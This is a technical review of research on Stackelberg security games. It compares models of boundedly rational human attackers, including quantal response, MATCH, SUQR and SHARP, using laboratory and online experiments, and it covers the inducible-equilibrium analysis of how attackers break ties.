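*Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) introduced BRQR and tested it on 40 players. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) reported the full study. Its players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They again chose one of eight doors protected by three guards, and they always saw the exact coverage. Each received 50 cents plus one cent per point and learned the outcomes only at the end. According to the paper, at least 80 people played each game.

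The researchers generated 1,000 random payoff sets to cover a wider range than the pirate experiment had. They sorted the sets into four groups by features such as how far the two players' interests conflicted. The three older sets that weren't zero-sum all fell into the same group. The researchers then discarded sets in which the competing methods recommended similar coverage. This left about 250, from which they took one typical set per group. The final experiment used these four sets and the three older sets, with ten strategies for each.

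They fitted $\lambda$ to the students' choices in the pirate experiment, which gave 0.76, and to a preliminary round with 80 other online workers, which gave 0.55. BRQR performed similarly with either value. The table gives the defender's average payoffs, calculated from the published coverages and choices and accurate to a few hundredths of a point. The first column of numbers is the predicted value of the equilibrium strategy.

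| Payoff set | Equilibrium, predicted | Equilibrium, realised | Maximin | COBRA | BRQR (λ = 0.76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New set A | 2.73 | −1.59 | −0.55 | −0.38 | 0.21 |
| New set B | 5.78 | −0.15 | −0.19 | 0.13 | 1.27 |
| New set C | 3.12 | −0.67 | −1.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| New set D | 4.90 | −2.06 | −1.22 | −1.13 | −0.13 |
| Pirate set one | 0.38 | −1.32 | −1.32 | −0.79 | −0.62 |
| Pirate set two | 0.79 | −0.98 | −1.36 | −1.11 | −0.68 |
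| Pirate set three | −0.21 | −1.85 | −1.75 | −1.25 | −1.04 |

BRQR beat the equilibrium strategy in all seven sets, and the difference was significant at the 1 percent level in six of them. In the seventh, pirate set two, the p-value was 0.20. The published percentages for that set are consistent with a group of 60 players, smaller than the others, which would have made a real difference harder to detect. The equilibrium strategy did better than COBRA on that set, although COBRA had done better when students played it.

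Against these players, the equilibrium strategy was no better overall than maximin, which ignores the attacker's payoffs. It did clearly better in two sets and clearly worse in two, and the results were close in the other three.

Comparing students with online players on the three pirate sets shows that the ranking of strategies depends on who is playing as well as on the payoffs. In set one, COBRA earned −0.33 against students and −0.79 online, while the strategy it was compared with earned −2.19 and −1.32, so COBRA's lead shrank from 1.86 points to 0.53. In set three, the equilibrium strategy had significantly beaten maximin when students saw the exact coverage, but online it came out slightly behind. COBRA also overtook the equilibrium strategy online, though with a setting of $\alpha$ that the original comparison had not included at that level of information. About a fifth of the online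 players went to door 5, which the equilibrium strategy leaves unguarded and where a theft loses the defender 5 points.

### What quantal response predicts

Attackers' choices differed from the target that a perfectly rational attacker would choose 67 percent of the time across the 70 games in the main experiment, and 73 percent of the time across the 35 games in the preliminary round. When Yang and colleagues used quantal response to predict a single target, the error rates were exactly the same. This is because its formula always gives the highest probability to the target with the highest expected payoff, which is also the one a perfectly rational attacker would choose.

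Quantal response's advantage was in predicting how the choices would spread over the eight targets. The prediction error was the square root of the sum of squared differences between each target's predicted and actual share of choices. In the main experiment, it was 0.76 for the perfectly rational model and 0.22 or 0.23 for quantal response. A defender who randomises needs to know this spread. If she knows that one in ten attackers will choose a particular target, she doesn't have to guess what any one attacker will do.

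The researchers also tested prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk. According to the theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. The researchers used it to predict a single target for each game, and 71 percent of choices differed from the prediction. With textbook parameters, the defence built on this prediction performed significantly worse than BRQR in all seven sets. Describing how people value risks more realistically did not help as long as the model assumed that everyone would choose the same target.

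COBRA allows for more than one choice of target, but some attackers choose targets outside its band. In new set B, an attacker gains only 1 at target 6 and loses 10 if a guard catches him. COBRA puts this target outside the band and leaves it unguarded. Of the players who faced COBRA, 14 percent attacked target 6 anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time. BRQR treats every target as a possible choice. It gave target 6 a coverage of 0.16, and only 2 percent of players attacked it.

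Quantal response did not account for players' tendency to attack the least guarded target. In new set A, the equilibrium strategy guards target 8 only 7 percent of the time. All eight targets were equally good for the attacker, but 36 percent of players chose this one. The prize was just 2 points, but they were almost certain to get it. The researchers extended the model by giving extra weight to the least guarded target, and tested the extension on four further payoff sets with about 80 players. It did significantly better than BRQR in the two sets where losing BRQR's least guarded target carried a large penalty for the defender. There was no significant difference in the two sets where that penalty was small.

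### Ties and mistakes

Part of the gap between the defender's predicted and realised value comes from assuming that attackers break ties in her favour, although both studies present their results as evidence about bounded rationality, meaning the limits on how well people calculate. In each of the four new sets, the equilibrium strategy makes all eight targets equally good for the attacker, so every choice is a best response. The defender's realised value still fell between 3.8 and 7 points below the prediction, and the tie-breaking assumption accounts for the whole shortfall in these games.

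The results for pirate set one can be used to roughly separate the two causes. An attacker who calculates perfectly but picks at random among the six tied doors would leave the defender with −1.02 instead of the predicted 0.38. The online players left her with −1.32, partly because 32 percent of them chose door 1 or door 6, where an unguarded treasure is worth slightly less than the other doors are on average. Ties therefore account for 1.40 points of the shortfall, and the players' departures from random choice among the tied doors account for another 0.30.

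The students did more damage, bringing the average to −2.19. At least 12 of the 40 must have chosen door 1 or door 8, because the defender loses at most 1.37 at any other door. Of the two, only door 8 is a best response, so the average doesn't show how many of these choices were mistakes.

People did respond to larger differences. In new set D, maximin leaves target 7 almost unguarded, so attacking it is worth about 2.4 points more to the attacker than attacking any other target. Of the players who faced maximin, 71 percent chose target 7, compared with 23 percent under the equilibrium strategy, where it tied with all the others. A defender who wants an attacker to choose a particular target has to make it visibly better for him, but under the equilibrium strategy she uses her guards to remove such differences.

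### From players to attackers

The stakes in both experiments were small. Online players spent an average of about 42 seconds on each of 40 games, and a point was worth one cent. Someone who plans an attack for months has more reason to compare targets carefully and may have help. Better calculation would keep him away from an unguarded door that is worth slightly less than the others, but it would not make him choose the door the defender prefers when several are tied.

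The games also removed several difficulties that a real attacker faces. Players were given a table of payoffs, and the online players saw the exact percentage of coverage for every target. An attacker who has to estimate these figures from surveillance will probably make more errors than the players did, and perhaps different ones. Quantal response represents all these errors with a single parameter, $\lambda$, and a value fitted to students or online workers may be wrong for a real attacker. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the players and the way they received information differ from a real security setting, but argue that the underlying habits of choice are general. They suggest starting with a cautious value of $\lambda$ that keeps the strategy close to the standard equilibrium, and adjusting it as evidence comes in.

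There is some evidence that the model carries over between groups. The value of 0.76 came from students in a laboratory, and it worked well on people who played online for much less money. But both groups played nearly the same game, with eight doors, three guards and payoffs on the same scale. The second value, 0.55, came from different players but the same seven payoff sets as the final test. In *Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Yang (2014) also tested security intelligence experts, using two later methods, SUQR and MATCH.

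The choice of payoffs limits the conclusions more than the choice of players does. Pita and colleagues picked three sets in which an unexpected choice by the attacker could greatly reduce the defender's payoff, and Yang and colleagues dropped sets in which the methods gave similar advice. Both decisions make sense in an experiment that compares methods, because games in which every method gives the same coverage can't show which is better. But because the sets were selected this way, BRQR's six significant wins in seven sets don't show how often an airport would gain by switching. If an airport's payoffs are close to zero-sum, or if attacks on its tied targets would do it about the same harm, keeping the equilibrium strategy risks much smaller losses than the defender suffered in these experiments.

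## Defences designed for imperfect attackers

BRQR earned more than the equilibrium strategy because its predictions of where people would attack were roughly right. If such predictions are wrong, a defender who relies on them can post her guards badly, and a security agency rarely has enough attacks on record to check them. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, therefore dropped the model of behaviour and looked for a strategy that limits the damage from any mistake the attacker makes. Over the next few years, researchers tried to determine whether defenders do better with this kind of guarantee or with an improved model of behaviour, mostly by having people play against both kinds of strategy.

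### MATCH

The method they proposed, MATCH, still works out the attacker's best response, target $q$, and maximises the defender's predicted value $v$ from an attack there. It adds a constraint for every other target $t$ that she doesn't cover completely:

$$v-U_d(t,\mathbf{c})\;\le\;\beta\,\bigl[U_a(q,\mathbf{c})-U_a(t,\mathbf{c})\bigr].$$

The left side is the defender's loss if the attacker attacks $t$ instead of $q$, and the bracket on the right is the attacker's own loss from that mistake. If he would lose very little, she can therefore lose only very little too, and she risks a large loss only where he would also lose a lot.

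The defender chooses $\beta$. If it is very large, the constraint hardly matters and MATCH returns the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. If it is 0, no mistake may cost her anything, which gives the same guarantee as the maximin strategy. In the game with one guard and two targets, the range between these extremes is narrow:

| β | Coverage of target 1 | Defender's payoff if he attacks target 2 | Defender's payoff if he attacks target 1 |
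|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.667 | −0.67 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.692 | −0.69 | −0.85 |
| 0 | 0.714 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The effect is larger in the game of pirates and treasure. With $\beta=1$ and the first set of payoffs, MATCH makes door 3 the attacker's best choice because a theft there hurts the defender little. This frees guards, which MATCH spreads over the doors where she has the most to lose.

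| Door | Coverage | Attacker's payoff | Attacker's loss compared with door 3 | Defender's payoff | Defender's loss compared with door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 2.94 | −3.21 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.89 | 1.16 | −1.43 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 3.05 | 0 | −0.27 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.66 | 1.39 | −1.66 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 2.43 | 0.62 | −0.89 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.05 | −1.00 | 0.73 |
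| 7 | 0.53 | 2.63 | 0.42 | −0.69 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 2.72 | −2.99 | 2.72 |

This coverage lowers the defender's predicted value from 0.38 to −0.27. In return, the attacker loses 2.72 by attacking door 8, whereas under the equilibrium strategy he loses nothing by attacking it and leaves her with −4.56. Against a quantal attacker with $\lambda=0.76$, she would get −0.96 with this coverage and −1.41 with the equilibrium coverage.

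### MATCH against BRQR

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH against BRQR on 104 sets of payoffs, with 363 online workers playing 8,823 games. The games again had eight doors and three guards, and the players saw the exact coverage. Four of the payoff sets came from the experiment that introduced BRQR. The researchers chose the other 100 from 1,000 random sets to range from cases where the two methods gave nearly the same coverage to cases where they differed sharply.

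On the 100 new sets, MATCH did significantly better than BRQR in 42 and significantly worse in 6, with no significant difference in the other 52. MATCH also did better in two of the four older sets and tied in the other two, so it did at least as well as BRQR in 98 of the 104. More than half of those 98 were ties, and since only 25 to 42 people played each new set, some of the ties may be real differences that the samples were too small to detect.

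The players' choices also fitted quantal response badly. A statistical test rejected its predicted spread of attacks in 83 of the 100 new sets, and BRQR won only three of the 17 where it did not. To check whether a wrong $\lambda$ explained BRQR's results, the researchers took 15 of the sets that MATCH had won, fitted a separate $\lambda$ to the earlier choices in each, and had 41 people play again. The fitted values ran from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value learned in one game would often have been wrong in another. MATCH won eight of the 15 and drew seven. Picking sets that MATCH had already won favoured MATCH, but BRQR had the advantage of being fitted to data from the same games.

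The study didn't include the equilibrium strategy. Its evidence that MATCH would beat the equilibrium depends on BRQR having done so earlier.

### SUQR

The failure of quantal response did not mean that every model of behaviour would fail. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the idea that attackers choose at random with a bias towards better targets, but changed what makes a target better. In their model, SUQR (subjective utility quantal response), the attacker doesn't calculate expected payoffs. He adds up a score from the coverage, the prize and the penalty:

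$$q_t=\frac{e^{\,w_1c_t+w_2U_a^{u}(t)+w_3U_a^{c}(t)}}{\sum_k e^{\,w_1c_k+w_2U_a^{u}(k)+w_3U_a^{c}(k)}}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues fitted the weights to the choices of 33 people in ten games, which gave $w_1=-9.85$, $w_2=0.37$ and $w_3=0.15$. Raising coverage by ten percentage points deterred these players about as much as cutting the prize by 2.7 points. The formula makes little sense as a way of valuing a gamble, since someone certain to be caught shouldn't care how big the prize is. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people rely on simple rules of thumb, and point to other fields where simple weighted sums have predicted well.

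Under SUQR, targets with equal expected payoffs can get very different scores. At the equilibrium coverage in the game with two targets, quantal response predicts an even split of attacks, but SUQR with these weights predicts that 93 percent will hit target 2, which the defender guards half as often as target 1. Earlier experiments had found that players favoured lightly guarded targets more than quantal response predicted. Nguyen and colleagues tested both models on 100 payoff sets. SUQR's predicted distribution of attacks fitted the players' choices in 51 percent of the sets, and quantal response's did in 8 percent. A version of SUQR with two more weights, for the defender's payoffs, fitted slightly fewer.

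SU-BRQR, which maximises the defender's payoff against a SUQR attacker, reversed the earlier result. In 22 payoff sets where the competing methods produced clearly different coverage, it did significantly better than MATCH in 13 and significantly worse in one, with no significant difference in the other eight. At least 45 online workers played each game. The study's experiments included 547 people and 11,102 games in total.

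The researchers then developed three improved versions of MATCH. The first measured the attacker's loss by his SUQR score instead of his expected payoff. The second kept expected payoffs but used SUQR to choose $\beta$, and the third made both changes. The table counts significant results out of 22.

| Opponent of SU-BRQR | SU-BRQR better | SU-BRQR worse |
|---|---|---|
| Original MATCH | 13 | 1 |
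| MATCH with SUQR scores | 8 | 2 |
| MATCH with tuned β | 8 | 2 |
| MATCH with both | 5 | 3 |

Much of SU-BRQR's lead therefore came from a better description of the players. When a robust method used the same description, it made little difference whether the defence relied on a model or a guarantee.

A fitted formula can still predict badly outside the conditions that produced its data. Under the equilibrium strategy in the first pirate set, doors 1 and 6 have no guard and a prize of only 1. SUQR with the published weights predicts that 86 percent of attackers would choose one of these doors, but in the earlier online experiment 32 percent did. The weights came from games in which the defender used MATCH or BRQR, and they may be a poor guide to how people respond to an unguarded door.

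Changing the size of the game had a smaller effect. With 24 targets and nine guards, SU-BRQR with the old weights beat MATCH significantly in eight sets and lost in three. With weights refitted to 388 choices from the larger game, it won 11 and lost one.

### Intelligence experts

Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the online workers with 27 current or former members of an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. These experts played the same 22 payoff sets with eight targets against the same defender strategies, so SU-BRQR still used weights learned from online workers.

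The experts played somewhat better than the workers. Fitting ordinary quantal response to each group gave a $\lambda$ of 0.91 for the experts and 0.77 for the workers. At these values, the experts were about 2.5 times as likely to choose a target over one worth a point less, and the workers about 2.2 times. The experts' choices had a higher expected payoff on average than the workers' in 34 of 44 games, but the difference was significant in only nine. The workers did significantly better in one game.

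SU-BRQR still earned the defender more than the equilibrium strategy, DOBSS, in all 22 payoff sets, and 19 of the differences were significant. Its lead over MATCH shrank, with six significant wins, three losses and 13 draws.

This is the best evidence in the laboratory studies against the claim that trained attackers would behave as the equilibrium assumes. It is limited, however, because the experts were few, they saw a table with the exact coverage, and the researchers had chosen payoff sets on which the methods disagreed. Part of SU-BRQR's lead over DOBSS may also come from ties rather than from bad choices by the experts.

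### Attackers who come back

Poachers and illegal fishermen attack repeatedly, so the defender collects data while the attackers gain experience. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) studied this with a five-round game in which nine rangers protected a wildlife park divided into 25 cells. Online workers were told how often each cell was guarded, and each chose one cell in which to set a snare. Each combination of behaviour model and animal layout had its own group of players. About 38 people per group completed all five rounds, which took 2.3 weeks on average. The defender used maximin in the first round, when she had no data. Before each later round, she refitted the model to the attacks so far and changed the patrols.

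Fitted to the first round, SUQR gave coverage a positive weight in two layouts (2.88 and 1.44), which implies that rangers attract poachers. Kar and colleagues prove that a defender who believes this should stop randomising. She would station her rangers permanently in a few cells, expecting poachers to go there, and leave the rest of the park unprotected.

The players had in fact avoided the most heavily guarded cells and chosen among those with low to moderate coverage. To fit this pattern, the researchers replaced the coverage $c$ in the formula with a perceived coverage:

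$$f(c)=\frac{\delta c^{\gamma}}{\delta c^{\gamma}+(1-c)^{\gamma}}.$$

The fitted curves were S-shaped, with $\gamma$ above 1. People treated low and moderate coverage as lower than it was and high coverage as higher, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts. With these curves in the model, the weight on coverage became negative.

Even the three corrected versions of SUQR that the study tested did significantly worse than maximin in the second round. One earned −5.26, while maximin earned −0.18. The first round had shown players only one set of odds, so it gave little information about how they would respond to others. The simplest version made up its losses by the fifth round in one of two layouts, and the other two versions never did. A bad second round may matter more than good patrols later if a park's animals can't be replaced.

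Kar and colleagues' own model, SHARP, addresses this problem and also allows for learning by the poachers. Of the players who had caught an animal, 75 percent attacked a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52 percent of those who had failed. SHARP gives each kind of cell an attractiveness $A$ between −1 and 1, which is the balance of past successes over failures there, averaged over the rounds. For kinds of cell that players haven't yet seen, it borrows the results from the five most similar ones. It then adjusts the attacker's score:

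$$(1-dA)\,[\,w_1f(c)+w_4D\,]+(1+dA)\,[\,w_2\phi+w_3U_a^{c}\,].$$

Here $D$ is the distance the poacher has to travel and $\phi$ is the number of animals. After successful attacks, the guards and the distance count for less and the animals count for more. The factor $d$ limits how much weight the data gets in the model, and rises from 1/4 after the first round to 1 after the fourth. In one of the paper's examples, the score of a cell where every first-round attack had succeeded rises from −0.29 to 0.86, which makes the cell about three times as likely a target relative to the others.

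SHARP did better than the competing models in every round after the first. In the second round, its payoff was −0.10 on the layout where SUQR got −5.26, so its advantage over maximin was small and its main benefit was avoiding a loss as large as SUQR's. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), a longer version of the study, also found SHARP superior with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia. Neither version reports a test of the equilibrium strategy. Bad early data could not have distorted that strategy because, like maximin, it needs no record of past attacks.

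### When accurate predictions don't help

Researchers usually compare models by how well they predict attacks, because testing every resulting strategy takes too long. In *Beware the Soothsayer*, Ford, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) checked whether the more accurate model also gives the defender a higher payoff. They measured this by "predictive reliability", the share of cases in which smaller prediction errors go with higher payoffs and the correlation between the two is stronger than −0.7.

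Predictive reliability was high for the games with 24 targets, at 91 percent when each model was measured by its largest error and 85 percent when measured by its average error. In a new experiment, players travelled through a small network to one of three destinations and lost their prize if the defender was guarding a link on their route. Across 15 networks and 394 valid participants, predictive reliability was between 22 and 24 percent, depending on the measure of error.

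The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The first calculation compared only two models, and a correlation between two points is always perfectly positive or perfectly negative, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. The network calculation compared several models, so a strong correlation was much less likely to occur by chance. Still, a defender who picked the most accurate model for her network would often have missed the best strategy.

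More data of the same kind would not have solved this, because the models' errors had mostly levelled off after training on 33 choices. The variety of the data mattered more than the amount. Under the maximin strategy, players saw 50 distinct combinations of prize and risk across the 15 networks. Under another strategy they saw 86, and models trained on those choices were twice as reliable, though the amount of data was about the same. A defender may therefore have to use patrols she wouldn't otherwise choose in order to learn how attackers think.

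Because these network games were zero-sum, the equilibrium strategy guarantees the defender at least its predicted value, whatever mistakes the attacker makes. A defender who switches to a strategy based on a fitted model of the attacker loses that guarantee, and the model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how much the defender will gain.

### Learned models and simulated attackers

A neural network can learn to predict the defender's payoff without any formula for the attacker's behaviour. In *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games*, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2021) trained one for each of 90 simulated games about inspecting traffic on a computer network. Each training example paired a random defender strategy with the payoff it earned against a simulated attacker. An evolutionary search then used the neural network's predictions to look for good strategies.

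The method matched or beat the exact equilibrium strategy in every group of games, against attackers who misjudge probabilities, follow quantal response or follow prospect theory. With four targets, the gain was at most 0.005, on payoffs between −1 and 1. The largest gain was with 128 targets and prospect-theory attackers, where the defender's average payoff rose from −0.462 to −0.347. The learned strategies' payoffs were also within about 0.005 of those from a search that was given the attacker's exact bias.

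But every game needed 5,000 examples, all from an attacker whose habits never changed. An airport can't try thousands of random patrol plans and record a terrorist's response to each. The quantal attackers were also very erratic. With $\lambda=0.8$ and payoffs this small, they were only 2.2 times as likely to attack a target worth a full point more. People in the laboratory showed about the same preference for an extra point, but in games with prizes of up to 10 points.

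### The cost against a rational attacker

MATCH needs the attacker's payoffs but no data on behaviour, and it takes much less computation than BRQR. In tests with up to 50 targets, Pita and colleagues found it faster by orders of magnitude, because it is a mixed-integer linear program, while BRQR has to maximise a function with several peaks. SU-BRQR has to maximise the same kind of function, and SHARP refits its model and repeats the search before every round. Kar and colleagues used an approximate solver to keep the computation manageable. All of these methods take more computation than finding the equilibrium with ORIGAMI.

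These strategies also do worse than the equilibrium strategy if the attacker is as rational as the equilibrium assumes. In the game with two targets, the best strategy against a quantal attacker with $\lambda=1$ loses 0.16 compared with the equilibrium strategy, and MATCH with $\beta=1$ loses less than 0.03. In the first pirate set, MATCH loses 0.65. That figure assumes the attacker chooses door 7 from six tied doors. If he chose among them at random, the equilibrium strategy would earn −1.02, which is worse than MATCH's −0.27, even against a perfectly rational attacker.

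Rahman and colleagues measured this loss in simulations of a computer network where the defender places decoys. They optimised strategies against quantal attackers with six different values of $\lambda$, then tested each strategy against all six attackers in four versions of the game. The quantal strategy beat the equilibrium strategy in all 144 combinations, including those where the assumed $\lambda$ was wrong by a factor of 100. In the 16-machine version they studied most closely, the margins were only 0.03 to 0.49 on payoffs of about −77. They also report gains of 46 to 175 percent across 25 other settings, but those games used rescaled payoffs, and the percentages are hard to reconcile with the margins of less than 1 percent in the 16-machine version.

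The fixed strategy for $\lambda=2$ was then tested against 18 attackers, many of whom didn't follow quantal response at all. It did better than the equilibrium strategy against 12 of them, about equally well against two, and worse against four, by between 0.12 and 0.24. Those four put all or much of their weight on a single best target. One of them chose his target by assuming that the defender used equal odds, and it happened to be the tied target that the attacker was assumed to choose in the equilibrium calculation.

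## Whether the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour

When several targets are tied, even a perfectly rational attacker has no reason to choose the one the defender prefers, because he gains nothing by doing so. Carelessness is therefore not the only possible reason that laboratory players and simulated noisy attackers hit a different one. The usual reply is that the defender can slightly change her probabilities of guarding each target, so that the one she prefers becomes strictly better for him. Guo and colleagues showed that such a change may not exist when guards have to follow fixed routes.

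### A game where no adjustment works

The paper's example has four targets and one guard, who can take one of four routes. Route A covers targets 1 and 2, route B covers target 3, route C covers target 4, and route D covers targets 2, 3 and 4. The following payoffs produce the results the paper reports.

| | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
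| Target 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Target 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Target 3 | 3 | −3 | 0 | −1 |
| Target 4 | 3 | −3 | 0 | −1 |

In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender uses routes A, B and C each a third of the time. Every target is then covered a third of the time and is worth 1 to the attacker. The calculation assumes that he attacks target 2, which gives her −1/3. If he attacks any of the other three, she gets −2/3.

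The attacker strictly prefers target 2 to target 1 only if the defender uses route A more than a third of the time, and he strictly prefers it to both target 3 and target 4 only if she uses route A less than a third of the time. These conditions conflict, so no odds make target 2 his only best response.

| Odds of routes A, B, C, D | Attacker's best response | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | Any target | −1/3 at target 2, otherwise −2/3 |
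| 0.32, 0.34, 0.34, 0 | Target 1 | −0.68 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | Target 3 or 4 | −0.67 |
| 0.49, 0, 0, 0.51 | Target 1 | −0.51 |

Small adjustments to the equilibrium therefore give her about −2/3, twice the predicted loss. She does better with the quite different strategy in the last row. Routes A and D together cover all four targets, and she can get as close to −1/2 as she likes by splitting the guard's time almost evenly between them.

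The routes cause the problem. If the guard could stand at any single target, the equilibrium coverage would be 1/5 at target 2 and 4/15 at each of the others. The defender could then make the attacker strictly prefer target 2 by moving a little coverage from it to the other three.

### Inducible targets and the utility guarantee

Guo and colleagues call a target inducible if some defender strategy makes it the attacker's only best response. In the example, targets 1, 3 and 4 are inducible and target 2 is not.

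They also define the utility guarantee of a strategy, which measures what the defender can count on if she plays that strategy or one extremely close to it. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for her odds of using each route and $\Gamma(\mathbf{x})$ for the attack set. The utility guarantee is

$$G(\mathbf{x})=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\ \sup_{|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{x}|<\varepsilon}\ \min_{t\in\Gamma(\mathbf{z})}U_d(t,\mathbf{z}).$$

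Taking the minimum means that the attacker breaks every tie against the defender. The supremum is the highest payoff she can get or approach with probabilities $\mathbf{z}$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $\mathbf{x}$, and the limit shrinks $\varepsilon$ to zero. In the example, the equilibrium strategy has a predicted value of −1/3 and a utility guarantee of −2/3.

The defender can get as close as she likes to her payoff from an attack on any inducible target in the attack set. Suppose target $t$ ties for the attacker's best payoff under $\mathbf{x}$, and another strategy $\mathbf{y}$ makes it his only best response. If she plays $\mathbf{y}$ with a small probability $\alpha$ and $\mathbf{x}$ otherwise, the advantage of $t$ under $\mathbf{y}$ breaks the tie. As $\alpha$ shrinks, her payoff approaches what she gets from an attack on $t$ under $\mathbf{x}$. No such $\mathbf{y}$ exists for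 a target that isn't inducible, so her utility guarantee is her payoff at the best inducible target in the attack set.

Some targets look alike to the attacker because they give him the same payoffs and lie on the same routes. The defender can't make him prefer one to another. Guo and colleagues treat such a group as a single target and assume he picks the member that is worst for the defender.

The inducible Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the defender strategy with the highest utility guarantee and the corresponding attack. Unlike the weak Stackelberg equilibrium, it always exists, because the defender only needs to be able to approach its value.

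The idea comes from von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, who showed that the payoffs a leader may end up with form an interval. The value of the strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the upper end. The lower end is the leader's pessimistic payoff, which is the most she can approach when every tie goes against her:

$$\sup_{\mathbf{x}}\ \min_{t\in\Gamma(\mathbf{x})}U_d(t,\mathbf{x}).$$

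The highest utility guarantee is equal to this lower end. In the game with four routes, the interval runs from −1/2 to −1/3.

### Computing the inducible equilibrium

A linear program tests whether a target $t$ is inducible by looking for the largest margin $u$ by which the attacker can prefer it:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & u\\ \text{subject to}\quad & U_a(t,\mathbf{x})\ge U_a(t',\mathbf{x})+u\ \text{ for every other target } t',\end{aligned}$$

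where $\mathbf{x}$ ranges over all the defender's mixed strategies. The target is inducible exactly when the largest margin is positive. The defender then removes every target that fails the test and solves the remaining game for its strong Stackelberg equilibrium, with one linear program per target or with a faster solver such as ASPEN.

Another example in the paper shows how much this can change the result. A single guard takes either a route that covers targets 1, 2 and 3 or one that covers only target 4.

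| | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Target 2 | 2 | −2 | 100 | 0 |
| Target 3 | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Target 4 | 4 | −8 | 30 | −3 |

For each target, the table below gives the attacker's largest possible margin, the defender's best odds among those that make the target a best response, and her payoff from an attack there.

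| Target attacked | Largest margin | Best odds of the longer route | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 9/14 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 9/14 | 8.79 |

The strong Stackelberg equilibrium uses each route half the time and predicts a payoff of 50 from an attack on target 2. But targets 1 and 3 tie with target 2 at those odds, and an attack on either gives the defender 0. She can't steer the attacker away from them, because target 2 is always worth exactly the average of targets 1 and 3 to him and so can never be better than both. The inducible equilibrium leaves out target 2 and uses the longer route just over nine fourteenths of the time. The attacker then goes to target 4 and she gets close to 8.79. (He expects to lose slightly wherever he goes, but the model doesn't let him stay at home.)

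The strong Stackelberg equilibrium's utility guarantee can be smaller than the inducible equilibrium's by an arbitrarily large factor. Guo and colleagues describe a family of games with $n$ targets in which the strong Stackelberg equilibrium guarantees the defender $1/(n-1)$, while the inducible equilibrium guarantees 1/2. With 101 targets, the guarantees are 0.01 and 0.5.

In tests with five guards and up to 400 targets, finding the inducible equilibrium took almost the same time as finding the strong one.

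### When guards can skip targets

The problem disappears if a guard can skip any of the targets on a route and the target that the attacker is assumed to hit has some coverage. Guo and colleagues prove that a strong Stackelberg equilibrium is then also an inducible one. Korzhyk and colleagues used the same condition on schedules to show that Stackelberg coverage is also Nash coverage.

In the proof, whenever a guard's route includes the assumed target, the defender sends the guard along the same route but leaves that target out. This lowers the target's coverage without changing any other target's coverage. The assumed target was already tied for best, so it becomes the attacker's only best response, which makes it inducible. The argument fails if the target has no coverage to begin with, because the defender then has none to remove.

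The airport's dog patrols meet this condition, but the air marshals' tours don't. Guards also can't skip targets if they protect everything within a certain distance, as a patrol boat might.

### How often the prediction is too high

Guo and colleagues estimated how common the problem is by generating random games with few guards and few routes, which they compare to port patrols by a small number of boats. They counted an equilibrium as overoptimistic if its predicted value was higher than its utility guarantee, and as suboptimal if another strategy had a higher guarantee. They ran 50 games in each of ten larger settings, with three or five guards.

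| Targets | Routes | Targets per route | Guards | Average routes per target | Overoptimistic | Suboptimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 18 | 38 | 3 | 1.14 | 38% | 4% |
| 600 | 20 | 40 | 3 | 1.33 | 32% | 10% |
| 800 | 28 | 38 | 3 | 1.33 | 26% | 10% |
| 800 | 28 | 40 | 3 | 1.40 | 26% | 6% |
| 400 | 24 | 24 | 3 | 1.44 | 22% | 6% |
| 800 | 30 | 40 | 3 | 1.50 | 24% | 6% |
| 600 | 22 | 42 | 3 | 1.54 | 24% | 6% |
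| 400 | 26 | 24 | 5 | 1.56 | 26% | 14% |
| 400 | 24 | 28 | 5 | 1.68 | 18% | 6% |
| 400 | 26 | 26 | 5 | 1.69 | 18% | 8% |

For the setting with 24 routes of 28 targets each, the conference version by Guo and colleagues says the equilibrium strategy was suboptimal in 26 percent of games instead of 6. This must be a misprint, because the predicted value was overoptimistic in only 18 percent of those games, and no strategy can beat an equilibrium strategy that achieves its predicted value.

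The equilibrium's predicted value was too high in 127 of the 500 games. In 89 of those, its strategy still had the highest utility guarantee available, so the defender's only mistake in using it would have been to expect too much. Even that mistake can matter. Guo and colleagues point out that agencies may use predicted values to decide how many guards to hire or boats to buy, and that researchers have used them to argue that equilibrium strategies beat schedules made by people.

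The share of overoptimistic games was highest where routes overlapped least. In the setting where 38 percent of games were overoptimistic, each target was on 1.14 routes on average, so many targets shared their only route with other targets and always had the same coverage as them. In the two settings where the share was 18 percent, the average was about 1.7 routes.

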